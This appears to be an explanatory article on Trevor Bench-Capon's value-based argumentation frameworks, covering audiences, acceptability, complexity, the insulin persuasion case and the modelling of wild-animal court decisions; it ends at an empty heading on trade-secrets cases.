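# Trevor Bench-Capon on persuasion between parties with different values: "Agreeing to Differ" and "Try to See It My Way"

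## Disagreement over values and how the two papers represent it

Trevor Bench-Capon (1953–2024) was a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool who worked on artificial intelligence and law and on computer models of argument. He came to both from philosophy, with an Oxford doctorate on whether God can be an object of reference, followed by six years in the British civil service (Atkinson, *Obituary*, 2024). There he drafted arguments from which a minister would choose the ones to use in Parliament (Atkinson, Prakken and Wyner, *Overview of Trevor Bench-Capon's Research*, 2013). Two of his papers use the same formal model to study disputes between people who rank values differently. *Agreeing to Differ*, published in *Informal Logic* in 2002, applies the model to the case of a diabetic who takes another person's insulin. *Try To See It My Way*, published in *Artificial Intelligence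 and Law* in 2003, applies it to old court cases about wild animals. The second paper grew out of an invited talk in Edinburgh on 27 June 2003, at the Ninth International Conference on AI and Law.

### Why rational people still disagree

Both papers open with the question of why people disagree when they share the facts and make no mistakes in logic. Bench-Capon first sets aside disputes that can be resolved. If one party lacks information, someone can supply it. If a party has all the information but cannot see what follows, a step-by-step proof will help. A party may also refuse a conclusion out of stubbornness, and then the problem is not really with the argument.

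Bench-Capon's 2003 paper uses the example of a dispute over income tax. A higher rate will narrow the gap between incomes, while a lower rate will encourage enterprise and may make everyone richer. Two people can believe both predictions and value both equality and enterprise. They can still want different tax rates, without either having made an error the other could point out, because one cares more about equality and the other more about enterprise.

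Bench-Capon follows Chaim Perelman, a legal philosopher who wrote *The New Rhetoric* with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca. Perelman contrasted argument with mathematical proof, which is correct or incorrect whoever reads it. He held that an argument about what to do is only more or less strong, depending on the audience it addresses. He drew his evidence from law, where each side appeals to different values and the judge looks to the values the legislature meant to protect.

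Bench-Capon's model represents an audience only by the order in which it ranks its values. Perelman's idea of an audience was much richer. He thought people also argue about which rule applies, what a value means and how to describe the facts. In the model, two people who both put equality first but mean different things by it would count as the same audience.

In *Value-based Argumentation*, a later survey of the field, Atkinson and Bench-Capon draw on the philosopher John Searle to argue that ranking values differently is not a mistake in the way that getting a fact wrong is. Beliefs about the past and present have to fit the one world there is, so a question of fact has a right answer. But when people decide what to do, they try to make the world fit their wishes, and there are many possible futures to choose from. A philosopher who thinks that some rankings of values are correct will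 not accept this argument. The model can be used either way, because it only shows what follows from each ranking.

An argument about what to do has, in both papers, a standard form:

> In circumstances C, do A, because doing A will promote some good G.

The good G differs from the result of the action. Raising income tax narrows the spread of incomes, and that result promotes the good of equality. An opponent can raise ordinary objections of fact and logic: the circumstances are not C, A would not promote G, or some other action would promote G just as well. An opponent can also deny that G is a good, or say that another action, which rules out A, would promote a different good H that matters more. Bench-Capon assumes that everyone in the dispute grants each value some weight, so no one can deny that G is a good. He builds the model to handle the objection that H matters more.

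### Building the model

The model builds on the *argumentation framework* of the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) set out to study how people argue and how a computer might do the same. His framework records only a set of arguments and which of them attack which, and leaves out their wording and premises. One can draw the arguments as dots and the attacks as arrows between them.

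Dung then asks which sets of arguments a person could reasonably hold together. No argument in the set may attack another, and whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member must attack it back. It must also be impossible to add more arguments to the set without breaking one of these conditions. Dung calls such a set a *preferred extension*.

Some disputes have several acceptable sets of arguments. If two arguments attack each other and no others are involved, a person can accept either one, and the framework provides no basis for choosing between them. If three arguments each attack the next in a ring, only the empty set is acceptable.

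Every attack in Dung's framework has full force. Bench-Capon thinks this suits mathematics and questions of fact but not practical argument, where people often admit that an objection is relevant and then decide that it does not weigh enough. So he adds values and audiences. A *value-based argumentation framework*, or VAF, has five parts:

> VAF = ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩

AR is the set of arguments and *attacks* records which arguments attack which, both as in Dung. V is a set of values, *val* gives each argument one value from V, and P is the set of audiences. A value here is a social good that accepting an argument promotes or defends. Atkinson and colleagues stress that Bench-Capon meant things like health, social equality or the sanctity of property, not numbers.

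An *audience* is everyone who ranks the values in the same order. The ranking only has to be consistent, so an audience that puts life above property and property above convenience must also put life above convenience. Bench-Capon notes that a person may change audience from one dispute to the next or halfway through an argument, and may start out undecided.

With a ranking in hand, one can separate an attack from a successful attack, which Bench-Capon calls a *defeat*. Write valprefₐ(v, w) for "audience a prefers value v to value w". Then:

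> A defeats B for audience a if and only if attacks(A, B) and not valprefₐ(val(B), val(A))

An attack on an argument succeeds unless the audience ranks that argument's value above the attacker's. If both arguments carry the same value, the attack succeeds for every audience, because no ranking can put a value above itself.

The *accepted set* of an audience is the set of arguments that satisfies Dung's conditions when defeats replace attacks. It is easy to find. We first remove every attack that fails for that audience. We then accept each argument that has no remaining attacker and reject every argument it defeats. This may leave other arguments without attackers, so we accept those too and continue until nothing changes.

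In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, a longer technical paper from 2003, Bench-Capon proves that each audience gets exactly one accepted set this way, and never an empty one, as long as no ring of attacks runs entirely within one value. This is because any ring with two or more values has an argument with a lower-ranked value attacking one with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the ring. Rings caused the unmotivated choices and empty sets in Dung's framework, so those disappear too.

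### What different audiences accept

In an example from the 2002 paper, academics argue that Britain must spend more on universities to maintain their standards. The government objects that it would have to raise taxes. This objection (T), whose value is not raising taxes, attacks the academics' argument (U), whose value is university standards.

For an audience that cares more about taxes, T's attack on U succeeds and the accepted set is {T}. For an audience that cares more about standards, the attack fails. Since nothing attacks T, this audience accepts both the argument and its attacker, {U, T}. Nofal, Dunne and Atkinson give the same result for any dispute that consists of a single attack.

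The academics can accept T even though one cannot both raise taxes and leave them alone, because accepting T only means granting that higher taxes are a real drawback. They can grant that and still think the drawback worth accepting. *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), Bench-Capon's first paper on the model, gives the example of income tax, where a person can grant that enterprise deserves a reward and still refuse to give up equality for it.

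The result depends on how one draws the arrows. Suppose U also attacks T, because the needs of universities are a reason against holding taxes down. Then U defeats T under the academics' ranking, and they accept only U. The model does not determine which drawing is right, so whoever represents the dispute has to decide.

The 2003 paper classifies an argument by which audiences accept it. The argument is *objectively acceptable* if it is in the accepted set of every audience, *subjectively acceptable* if it is in the accepted sets of some audiences but not all, and *indefensible* if it is in none. The 2002 paper defines subjective acceptance as acceptance by at least one audience, so objectively acceptable arguments are also subjectively acceptable.

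"Objectively" is a strong word for what the definition establishes. In the university example, T is objectively acceptable and U only subjectively so, yet an audience that puts standards first will still want to spend the money. An argument's status also holds only for the framework as written, and adding one new argument can change it.

The most useful illustration is a ring of four arguments in which A attacks D, D attacks C, C attacks B and B attacks A. In Dung's framework a person could hold either {A, C} or {B, D}, with no reason to prefer one pair to the other. Now give each argument one of two values, Red or Blue. Bench-Capon works through the possible arrangements:

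| Red arguments | Blue arguments | Accepted if Red ranks higher | Accepted if Blue ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | B, D | A and C | B and D |
| A | B, C, D | A and C | B and D |
| A, D | B, C | A and C | A and C again |

When A and C are Red and B and D are Blue, every attack is between arguments with different values, so the ranking of the values decides which attacks succeed. If Red ranks higher, the attacks on A and C fail, while A defeats D and C defeats B. If Blue ranks higher, the attacks on B and D fail, and B and D defeat A and C. The two audiences therefore accept no argument in common. If neither changes its ranking and nobody has a new argument, they can only agree to differ.

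When A and D are Red and B and C are Blue, A's attack on D and C's attack on B are each between arguments with the same value, so no ranking can block them. If Red ranks higher, B's attack on A fails, so A stands and defeats D. D was the only attacker of C, so C also stands and defeats B. If Blue ranks higher, D's attack on C fails, so C stands and defeats B. With B defeated, A stands and defeats D. Both audiences therefore accept {A, C}, even though they disagree about which value matters more.

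The hope of persuasion in both papers rests on this result, which depends on arguments sharing values. If every argument had its own value, any argument with an attacker would fail for an audience that ranked the attacker's value first, so no attacked argument could be objectively acceptable. Similarly, an argument can be indefensible only if it has an attacker with the same value, since otherwise some audience could save it by ranking its value first.

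The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the arguments are labelled with values. The arrangement that ends in deadlock differs from the one that ends in full agreement only in that C and D have swapped values. If two careful people could reasonably label those two arguments differently, the model will produce opposite results for them about whether the dispute can end in agreement.

### What the model assumes

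The function *val* assigns exactly one value to each argument. This assumption is the most open to doubt, and there is evidence that people see several values in one argument.

In the model, an argument either promotes its value or does not. A tax rise that slightly narrows the income gap counts the same as one that halves it. An audience that ranks equality above enterprise must then prefer the smallest gain in equality to the largest gain in enterprise, which few people would accept as a description of their own views. The model also treats the consequences of each action as known and certain. Bench-Capon says in a footnote that he makes both simplifications for clarity.

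The ban on rings within a single value needs more of a defence, and Bench-Capon defends it differently in different papers. In the technical paper of 2003, he calls such a ring a sure sign of flawed reasoning. He says that an odd ring is a paradox and an even ring is a dilemma that people should resolve before they argue. In *Agreeing to Differ* he is more careful and allows for the occasional inescapable dilemma that no rational method could settle.

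If two swimmers are drowning and there is only one rope, the argument for throwing it to the first and the argument for throwing it to the second attack each other, and both rest on the value of life. Neither argument is badly reasoned, but the model cannot resolve the conflict because it settles conflicts only by ranking one value above another.

### The cost of checking every audience

The set of arguments that one known audience accepts is quick to compute, and the work grows in proportion to the number of arguments and attacks. But checking whether an argument is objectively acceptable may require trying every audience. With k values there are k! possible rankings (k × (k − 1) × … × 1), so three values give 6 rankings and ten give 3,628,800.

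Bench-Capon wrote in 2002 that finding out whether an argument is objectively acceptable is "always tractable, for a small number of values". Two years later, in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*, Dunne and Bench-Capon proved results that seem to conflict with this claim. Deciding whether at least one audience accepts an argument is NP-complete, and deciding whether every audience accepts it is coNP-complete.

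NP-complete means, roughly, that a "yes" answer is easy to check but may be hard to find. If someone names an audience that accepts the argument, anyone can confirm this by computing that audience's accepted set. Nobody knows a method that always finds such an audience in time bounded by a fixed power of the dispute's size. Such a method would also solve many other famous hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For coNP-complete problems, "no" is the answer that is easy to check, so a single audience that rejects the argument is enough to show that it is not objectively acceptable.

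Dunne and Bench-Capon's proof starts from a standard hard problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables makes a logical formula true. They give each variable its own deadlocked ring of four arguments with two alternating values. Ranking one value higher stands for "true", and ranking the other higher stands for "false". They then add an argument for the whole formula and one attacker for each of its clauses. A ring defeats a clause's attacker when the ranking gives its variable a truth value that satisfies the clause. Some audience accepts the formula's argument exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the formula, so a fast way to find that audience would also solve the logic problem quickly.

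This construction also shows why the two statements are compatible. It turns a formula with n variables into a dispute with 2n + 1 values, and the problem is hard when the number of values can grow without limit. With four values, there are at most 24 rankings to try, however many arguments the dispute contains.

The number of values at which checking every ranking becomes impractical is a matter of judgement. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) calls it impractical at ten. That is a little strict for a small dispute, since a computer can get through a few million quick checks, but at twenty values the number of rankings passes two quintillion. The paper also proves that both problems stay hard even when no more than two arguments share any one value. Keeping the number of values small therefore helps, but limiting the number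 of arguments per value helps only if the pattern of attacks is also simple. For example, with at most two arguments per value, the problems are easy when the dispute splits into two camps with no attacks inside either camp.

Dunne and Bench-Capon also reply that a real lawsuit or political decision involves only a few audiences, even if it involves many values. If two parties' rankings are known, two quick computations show what each accepts. This is a narrower result than objective acceptance, because a third person with a different ranking, such as a judge on appeal, may reject an argument that both parties accept.

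## Persuading someone who ranks values differently

Both papers recommend that speakers argue from the listener's ranking of values rather than their own. People accept an argument only if it holds up under their own ranking, so the reasons that convinced the speaker may not convince the listener. Atkinson and Wyner (2013), in *The Value of Values*, trace part of this idea to Floriana Grasso's computer models of arguments for healthier living.

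### The diabetic and the insulin

Both papers apply the rule to a case that the legal philosopher Jules Coleman devised. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident. Before he falls into a coma, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out and takes some of her insulin. Coleman holds that Hal was justified but owes Carla compensation. The law professor George Christie disagrees about the compensation. In *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co* (2006), he argues that a person who destroys property to save a life owes nothing, so long as nobody involved caused the danger by their own fault. He cites an English case from 1609 in which a passenger threw another man's goods off a Thames barge to keep it from sinking, and the court left the owner to bear the loss.

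The 2003 paper reduces the dispute to three arguments:

- **Necessity** (life): Hal may take the insulin, because otherwise he will die.
- **Ownership** (property): Hal must not take it, because it is Carla's.
- **Replacement** (property): Hal must replace it once the emergency is over.

The three arguments form a cycle. The ownership argument attacks the necessity argument. The replacement argument attacks the ownership argument, because Carla has less to complain about if Hal replaces her insulin. The necessity argument attacks the replacement argument, because Christie thinks Hal may take the insulin even if he is too poor to replace it.

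If an audience ranks life first, ownership's attack on necessity fails, so necessity stands and defeats replacement. Nothing else attacks ownership, so this audience accepts it too, as a real objection that Hal's survival outweighs. If an audience ranks property first, necessity's attack on replacement fails, so replacement stands and defeats ownership, leaving nothing to defeat necessity. Both audiences therefore accept that Hal may take the insulin, but only the property-first audience accepts that he must replace it.

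A speaker who ranks life first can persuade a listener who ranks property first by pointing out that Hal will have to replace the insulin, but not by insisting that life matters more. The agreement is fragile because it depends on the replacement. If Hal is penniless, and the listener decides that a duty he cannot meet does nothing for Carla, then ownership defeats necessity and the listener no longer agrees. Christie based his objection on this case.

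### Offering reasons one does not share

Bench-Capon admits that speakers who follow the rule may have to offer reasoning they themselves do not find persuasive, which seems insincere. He replies that they can still be sincere, since they believe the claim itself "by [their] own lights".

The insulin case shows a problem with this reply. Christie ranks life first and thinks Hal has no duty to replace the insulin. But to persuade a listener who ranks property first, he has to argue that Hal must replace it. He would then be insincere even though he believes the conclusion, because he would be asserting something he thinks false to win agreement to it. He would also strengthen the listener's belief in a duty that Christie denies.

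There is no difficulty in the other direction. A property-first speaker can tell a life-first listener that Hal will die without the insulin. The speaker believes this and also accepts the necessity argument, but only because Hal will replace what he took.

Christie can honestly say: "You put property first. On your view Hal must replace the insulin, and that answers Carla's complaint, so you should accept that he may take it." This commits him only to what follows from the listener's ranking, which is what the model calculates. So Bench-Capon's claim holds if the speaker makes clear that the argument relies on the listener's ranking. In his dialogue game, however, a player puts forward an argument in the same way whether or not they believe it.

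### The dialogue game

A speaker often does not know the listener's ranking in advance. In the 2002 paper Bench-Capon therefore sketches a game in which the ranking comes out as the two parties argue. He adapts it from a game that he and Paul Dunne had designed for Dung's frameworks. A defender states a claim and a challenger tries to show that it cannot be defended. The original game has three moves:

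- **COUNTER**: either player answers the other's last argument with one that attacks it.
- **BACKUP**: a challenger with no attack on the latest argument returns to an earlier one of the defender's and attacks that in a different way.
- **RETRACT**: the defender returns to the original claim and tries another defence, giving up the combination of arguments that failed.

Players may not use an argument if one already played attacks it, so a defender sometimes has to retract. Suppose two arguments attack the claim, and the defender answers the first with an argument that rules out the only answer to the second. The challenger then returns to the claim and plays the second attack. The defender must retract the earlier answer and find a different one that leaves the answer to the second attack available.

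A defender who wins this original game may keep the claim, but the challenger need not accept it, because Dung's framework may contain another acceptable set that leaves the claim out. When values are ranked, each ranking gives only one acceptable set, so a challenger who chose the ranking and still lost must accept the claim.

The challenger chooses the ranking with an added move, **VALUE**. When one argument attacks another that has a different value, the challenger may declare that the attacked argument's value ranks higher. The attack then fails, and play returns to the attacked argument. The challenger may not contradict earlier declarations or what they jointly imply. For example, a challenger who ranks liberty above life and life above property must also rank liberty above property. After a declaration, neither player may use an attack that fails under the declared ranking.

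Only the challenger may play VALUE, because the challenger is the one to be persuaded. If defenders could declare a ranking, they could win by announcing their own, without persuading anyone. A drawback is that the challenger has to be consistent but not candid, so a challenger who simply wants to resist can declare any ranking that helps.

The game also bars a line of argument from returning to a value it has left, because the return would not affect whether the original claim survives. Suppose a property-based argument attacks a life-based claim, and a second life-based argument attacks the property-based one. If life ranks higher, the claim resists the attack without help. If property ranks higher, the second life-based argument cannot defeat the property-based one.

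The same holds for longer lines of argument. A distant argument can affect the claim only if every attack between them succeeds, so each argument's value must rank at least as high as the value of the argument it attacks. Once a line reaches a value ranked above life, an argument further back that promotes life cannot affect the claim. This reasoning applies only if the challenger has ranked all the values. While the challenger has no preference between two values, attacks between arguments that promote them succeed in both directions, so an argument that repeats an earlier value can still affect the claim.

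### The six-argument version

In the 2002 paper, Bench-Capon plays the game on a fuller version of the insulin case. He starts with four arguments from Coleman and Christie, then adds two to see whether someone could resist Christie's view that Hal owes nothing. The table gives each argument a short name and shows which audiences accept it.

| Argument | Value | Attacks | Life first | Property first |
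|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity: Hal may use another's property to save his life | Life | Theft | Rejected | Accepted |
| Ownership: it is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights | Property | Necessity | Accepted | Rejected |
| Compensation: if Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights | Property | Ownership, danger | Rejected | Accepted |
| Poverty: Hal may take it even if he cannot pay, as no one should die for being poor | Life | Compensation | Accepted | Rejected |
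| Theft: poverty is no defence to theft | Property | Poverty | Accepted | Accepted |
| Danger: Hal is endangering Carla's life | Life | Necessity | Accepted | Rejected |

Without values, the defender cannot win. The defender claims necessity, and the challenger attacks with either ownership or danger. The defender answers with compensation, and the challenger replies with poverty. The only argument that attacks poverty is theft, which the defender cannot use because their own argument, necessity, attacks it. No argument is defensible without values, since the attacks form two overlapping rings of five arguments each.

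With values, the game begins in the same way, but after compensation the challenger can no longer play poverty, because that would reintroduce the value of life into a line that has moved on to property. The challenger will lose unless a VALUE move helps. If the challenger attacked with danger, declaring life above property works because compensation can then no longer defeat danger, and danger defeats necessity. If the challenger attacked with ownership, the same declaration fails because it cancels ownership's attack on necessity. The challenger should then back up, attack necessity with danger, and declare life above property after the defender replies.

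The defender has failed to persuade the challenger but need not give up the claim, because what the defender accepts depends on the defender's own ranking of values.

Oddly, the audience that cares most about life rejects the argument for saving Hal's life, while the audience that cares most about property accepts it. One reason is that "life" covers both Hal's life and Carla's. Another is how the model treats the objection that Carla is in no danger if Hal compensates her properly. Whether that is true is a question of fact, so ranking life above property should not affect the answer. But the model labels the objection "property", so it fails against any argument labelled "life". In later work, Atkinson and Bench-Capon assign factual arguments the value of truth, which every audience must rank highest.

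### How one new argument changes "objective" acceptance

With only the first four arguments, both audiences accept Hal's right to take the insulin. The life-first audience accepts necessity, ownership and poverty, which is Christie's position, and the property-first audience accepts necessity, compensation and poverty. Necessity is therefore objectively acceptable. Adding the theft argument does not change this, but adding danger does, because the life-first audience then rejects necessity. The audiences now disagree because someone raised a new argument, although nobody has changed their values or corrected a mistake.

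The new argument also fits badly with Coleman's story. In Christie's retelling, Hal first makes sure he has left Carla enough insulin for her daily dose. If that fact defeats the danger argument for every audience, the necessity argument becomes objectively acceptable again.

The attacks also have a gap, because danger attacks necessity but not poverty, although poverty also implies that Hal may take the insulin. The life-first audience therefore rejects the argument that Hal may take the insulin but accepts that a penniless Hal may take it. If danger attacked poverty as well, this audience would reject poverty and accept compensation. Compensation would then be objectively acceptable, and Coleman would have won the point about payment with both audiences.

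### Two routes to agreement

In the game, a defender with a single claim is sure to succeed only if the claim is objectively acceptable, because the challenger is free to declare any ranking that defeats it. If the listener's ranking is already settled, the defender needs only a claim that stands under that ranking. A committed property-first listener, for example, can be persuaded of necessity even in the six-argument version.

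Bench-Capon finds a second route when each party has a claim of their own to defend. Suppose the defender says that Hal may take the insulin and the challenger says that he must pay for it. The challenger has to put property above life to protect the compensation argument from the poverty argument. The challenger then can't put life above property to protect the danger argument from the compensation argument. The compensation argument therefore defeats the danger argument, and the challenger must accept that Hal may take the insulin.

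The defender is in the same position. The necessity claim holds only if property ranks first, and under that ranking the compensation claim holds too. To keep their own claim, each party must accept the other's. Bench-Capon calls this *mutual persuasion*. He compares it to the familiar tactic of getting someone to reveal their values on an uncontroversial issue, then showing that those values commit them to something more debatable.

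The tactic works only on people who keep to their declared ranking and care enough about their own claim. Otherwise, the challenger could drop the demand for payment, or escape a commitment that the game treats as binding by changing audience partway through.

Mutual persuasion also requires a ranking of values under which both claims are accepted. Christie wants to say that Hal may take the insulin and that poverty excuses him from paying. In the six-argument version, no audience accepts both the necessity and poverty arguments, so Christie cannot keep both claims by choosing a different ranking. He would have to answer the danger argument.

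### Letting rankings emerge

The 2002 paper left the rules for defending several claims at once to future work. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007) provide a game for this in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*. They agree with Searle that people seldom begin a debate with a finished ranking of values, and more often form one while working out what to do. A person starts with some arguments they want to keep, some they want to reject and others they would accept if needed. An opponent attacks the arguments they want to keep. In this game the defender declares the preferences between values, because the aim is to work out a position rather than to convert a challenger.

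The defender first tries the reply that requires the least commitment, which is an extra argument that defeats the attacking argument without any new ranking of values. If none is available, the defender declares that the attacked argument's value ranks higher than the attacking argument's. The defender turns last to replies that need both a new argument and a new preference. If the defence succeeds, the declared preferences describe the audiences that can hold the position.

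Bench-Capon and colleagues rework the insulin case with twelve arguments and treat each person's life and each person's wealth as separate values. When both Hal and Carla have money, they can agree that Hal takes the insulin and compensates her. This requires only that they rank Hal's life above Carla's wealth and Carla's life above Hal's wealth.

When Hal has no money, Coleman's position requires ranking Carla's life above Hal's wealth, while Christie's requires ranking Hal's life above Carla's wealth. The paper concludes that they differ over whose interests to favour, but one person could hold both preferences. Coleman and Christie may also be judging different situations, because Carla has no money to buy more insulin in Coleman's position but does in Christie's.

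Two parties can agree on an action without ranking values the same way. In *Agreeing what to do*, Black and Atkinson describe two software agents choosing a restaurant. One ranks distance highest and the other ranks cost highest. The cost-focused agent proposes a Chinese restaurant because it is cheap. The distance-focused agent prefers an Italian one because it is near, but recommends it as cheap. The cost-focused agent agrees, and neither needs to know how the other ranks the values.

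This is also a clear case of sincere persuasion. The first agent offers a reason it believes is true but gives less weight, whereas Christie would have had to offer one he rejects. Black and Atkinson assume that their agents do not mislead one another.

Black and Atkinson prove that every such dialogue ends, and that it ends in agreement if some action is then acceptable to both agents. But a poor choice of argument can prevent agreement. In one of their examples, an agent has two arguments for the same action and picks the one that its partner cares less about. The partner replies with an objection that the first agent had not considered, and this changes the first agent's mind too. Both give up, although the other argument would have led to agreement. They suggest that agents should learn from the dialogue what their partner values and choose their arguments accordingly.

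Choosing arguments better cannot help when each agent has only one argument, the arguments support different actions, and each agent ranks the value its own argument promotes first. For such cases they propose a further dialogue in which the agents bargain over how to rank the values. In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon extend the model so that people can also argue about which ranking is right.

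## Explaining court decisions by a ranking of values

In the insulin case, we start from a ranking of values and work out which arguments an audience accepts. In the 2003 paper, Bench-Capon also works in the opposite direction. He takes a case that a court has already decided, writes the arguments on both sides as a VAF, and explains the decision by identifying the ranking that would lead an audience to it.

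Bench-Capon applies the method to three old disputes about wild animals. Donald Berman and Carole Hafner introduced these cases to the study of AI and law in 1993. They argued that when precedents do not settle a case, the judge should ask which social purposes each outcome would serve. The values in Bench-Capon's method represent those purposes.

- ***Keeble v Hickeringill*** (England, 1707): Keeble lured ducks to his pond, shot them and sold them. Hickeringill fired guns out of malice to scare them away. The court found for Keeble.
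- ***Pierson v Post*** (New York, 1805): Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson stepped in, killed it and carried it off. The court found for Pierson.
- ***Young v Hitchens*** (England, 1844): Young, a commercial fisherman, had almost closed a net of 140 fathoms (about 256 metres) around some fish. Hitchens went through the gap and caught them. The court found for Hitchens.

### The fox and the ducks

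Five arguments bear on Post's claim to the fox. The claim itself has no value attached, so any attacker that stands will defeat it.

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Not caught: Post had not caught the fox | Clear law | Post's claim |
| Prospect: he had every prospect of catching it | Clear law | Not caught |
| Pursuit: pursuit is not enough (from Justinian's Roman law) | Clear law | Prospect |
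| No seizure: a hunter need not physically seize the animal (from the jurist Barbeyrac) | Useful activity | Pursuit, possession |
| Possession: a clear rule requires possession | Clear law | No seizure |

The last two arguments attack each other, so the outcome depends on the ranking. If an audience ranks clear law first, the no-seizure argument fails against both of its targets. The pursuit argument then stands and defeats the prospect argument. Nothing is left to defeat the not-caught argument, so Post loses. If an audience ranks useful activity first, the no-seizure argument stands and defeats the pursuit argument. The prospect argument then defeats the not-caught argument, and Post wins.

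The majority, in an opinion by Judge Tompkins, decided as an audience that ranks clarity first would. Judge Livingston, who dissented, wanted the law to protect fox hunting because it rids farmers of foxes. The model represents him as ranking useful activity first.

Bench-Capon offers two readings of *Keeble*. In the first, the argument that Keeble owned the land attacks the argument that he had not caught the ducks. Hickeringill's side replies that the ducks were not confined, which is an argument from clear law. Keeble wins if property ranks above clarity, and Bench-Capon thinks the court decided the case this way. The second reading follows Berman and Hafner and ignores the land. If economic activity ranks above clarity, the argument that Keeble was earning his living defeats the argument that he had not caught the ducks.

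### The fish

*Young* is the most elaborate of the three cases, because both men were fishing for a living.

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Not caught: Young had not caught the fish | Clear law | Young's claim, unfairness |
| Prospect: he had every prospect of catching them | Clear law | Not caught |
| Livelihood: he was earning his living | Economic activity | Not caught |
| Competition: Hitchens was competing with him | Economic activity | Prospect, livelihood |
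| Unfairness: the competition was unfair | Economic activity | Competition |
| Courts' role: courts should not rule on what competition is unfair | Role of the courts | Unfairness |

Without the last argument, Young wins whether economic activity or clarity ranks higher. If economic activity does, the unfairness argument resists its only attacker and defeats the competition argument, so the livelihood argument stands and defeats the not-caught argument. If clarity does, the competition argument cannot defeat the prospect argument, which therefore defeats the not-caught argument. This is the ring of four arguments in which two neighbours share each value, so both audiences agree.

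Hitchens therefore needs a new argument, which is in the last row of the table. If the role of the courts ranks above economic activity, the argument about the courts' role defeats the unfairness argument, and the competition argument stands. Bench-Capon concludes that the court ranked its own proper role even above economic activity.

Under Bench-Capon's definitions, Hitchens wins only if the role of the courts ranks above economic activity and economic activity ranks above clarity. Of the six possible rankings of these three values, only this one gives the court's decision. Ranking the role of the courts first is not enough, because if clarity ranks above economic activity, the competition argument defeats the livelihood argument but not the prospect argument. The prospect argument then defeats the not-caught argument, and Young still wins.

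The result also depends on Bench-Capon leaving out the rule that pursuit is not enough, which attacked the prospect argument in *Pierson* but does not appear in his diagram of *Young*. He may have thought that a nearly closed net amounts to more than pursuit. If someone adds the rule, an audience that ranks clarity above both economic activity and useful activity will reject the prospect argument and find for Hitchens, even without the argument about the role of the courts, so Young's claim is no longer acceptable to every audience.

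### The ranking that emerges

From the three decisions Bench-Capon infers this order:

> role of the courts > property and economic activity > clear law > useful activity

Bench-Capon leaves property and economic activity unranked against each other. The decisions support some parts of the ranking better than others. In *Pierson*, clear law outranks useful activity. In *Young*, the role of the courts outranks economic activity, which outranks clear law. Property has to rank above clear law only if Keeble won because he owned the land, since his livelihood would otherwise be enough to win him the case. No case sets property against the role of the courts, so the decisions do not show which ranks higher.

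In 2005 Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Chorley filled one of these gaps with a larger model. Their paper, *Persuasion and Value in Legal Argument*, listed 24 arguments from the three cases and several later ones. In *Conti v ASPCA* (New York, 1974), a parrot named Chester escaped from an animal charity and a man named Conti caught him. The charity took Chester back, and the court upheld its right to do so. In the model, the argument that an owner may recover a domesticated animal rests on the value of property. It attacks an argument that rests on clarity of the law, so the charity can win only if property does not rank below clarity.

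The larger model also includes a case for trying out the ranking. In *Ghen v Rich* (Massachusetts, 1881), a whaler named Ghen harpooned a whale that later washed ashore, where someone else found and sold it. By the custom of the trade, the whale belonged to Ghen. Bench-Capon and colleagues label the argument from custom with the value "role of the courts", because a court that upholds a settled custom is not making law at its own discretion. This argument attacks an argument from clear law. The ranking from the first three cases puts the role of the courts above clarity, so it gives the whale to Ghen, as the court did. This is only modest support for the ranking, because the modellers knew the outcome when they chose the arguments and labels.

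Bench-Capon infers the ranking from the decisions, so a single case barely tests the method, because any ranking that produces the court's decision counts as an explanation. If each decision can be produced by some ranking, the method could fail only if two cases required opposite rankings, and the three original cases give little opportunity for that. Only one pair of values, economic activity and clarity, is tested by two of the cases, *Young* and *Keeble*, and only on the second reading of *Keeble*, which is not the one Bench-Capon prefers.

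The order also combines decisions from two English courts and one in New York, spanning 137 years, although the same paper says that rankings differ between jurisdictions and change over time. It may therefore not be the ranking of any actual audience. One could give each court its own ranking, but then any conflict between two cases could be explained as a change in values, and one case could no longer be used to test a ranking inferred from another.

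A court may also reach its decision without ranking the values in question. In a second analysis of *Pierson*, Bench-Capon and colleagues represent Tompkins as denying that the law should consider the public benefit of hunting. In the 2003 model, Tompkins gives that benefit some weight but ranks clarity above it. Both versions produce the same decision, so we cannot tell from the decision which one is right.

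### Where rankings come from

Bench-Capon names legal culture, social attitudes and ideology as the sources of a court's ranking of values. For legal culture he draws on Christie, who compared legal systems by features such as how freely judges interpret statutes and how much discretion they have. Some of these features hardly change, while others alternate between extremes. For example, judges gain discretion until their decisions become intolerably inconsistent, and then lose it until the rules feel too confining.

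Courts can come to apply an unchanged law differently as social attitudes change. When the standard working week in Britain shrank from six days to five, judges adjusted the rules on unemployment and sickness benefits through case law. Their decisions on who may stay in the marital home after domestic violence also came to reflect the changing position of women after 1945. As an example of ideology, Bench-Capon cites a 1980s ruling by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, that a subsidy for London's public transport was illegal. He links it to the right-wing thinking of the period.

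Judges seldom discuss values, even if values decide their cases. Bench-Capon attributes this to legal training, during which lawyers absorb the values of their legal system. Judges and lawyers in one system belong to much the same audience, so they need not state what everyone takes for granted. He expects them to discuss values openly only in landmark cases, when the consensus has shifted enough to change the law.

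This is plausible, but it makes an inferred ranking hard to check, because judges will usually not state their ranking in the judgment. The consensus also has limits. Tompkins and Livingston sat on the same court and disagreed about the fox. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that the US Supreme Court split five to four in almost a fifth of its cases between 2000 and 2018.

### Tests on trade-secrets cases

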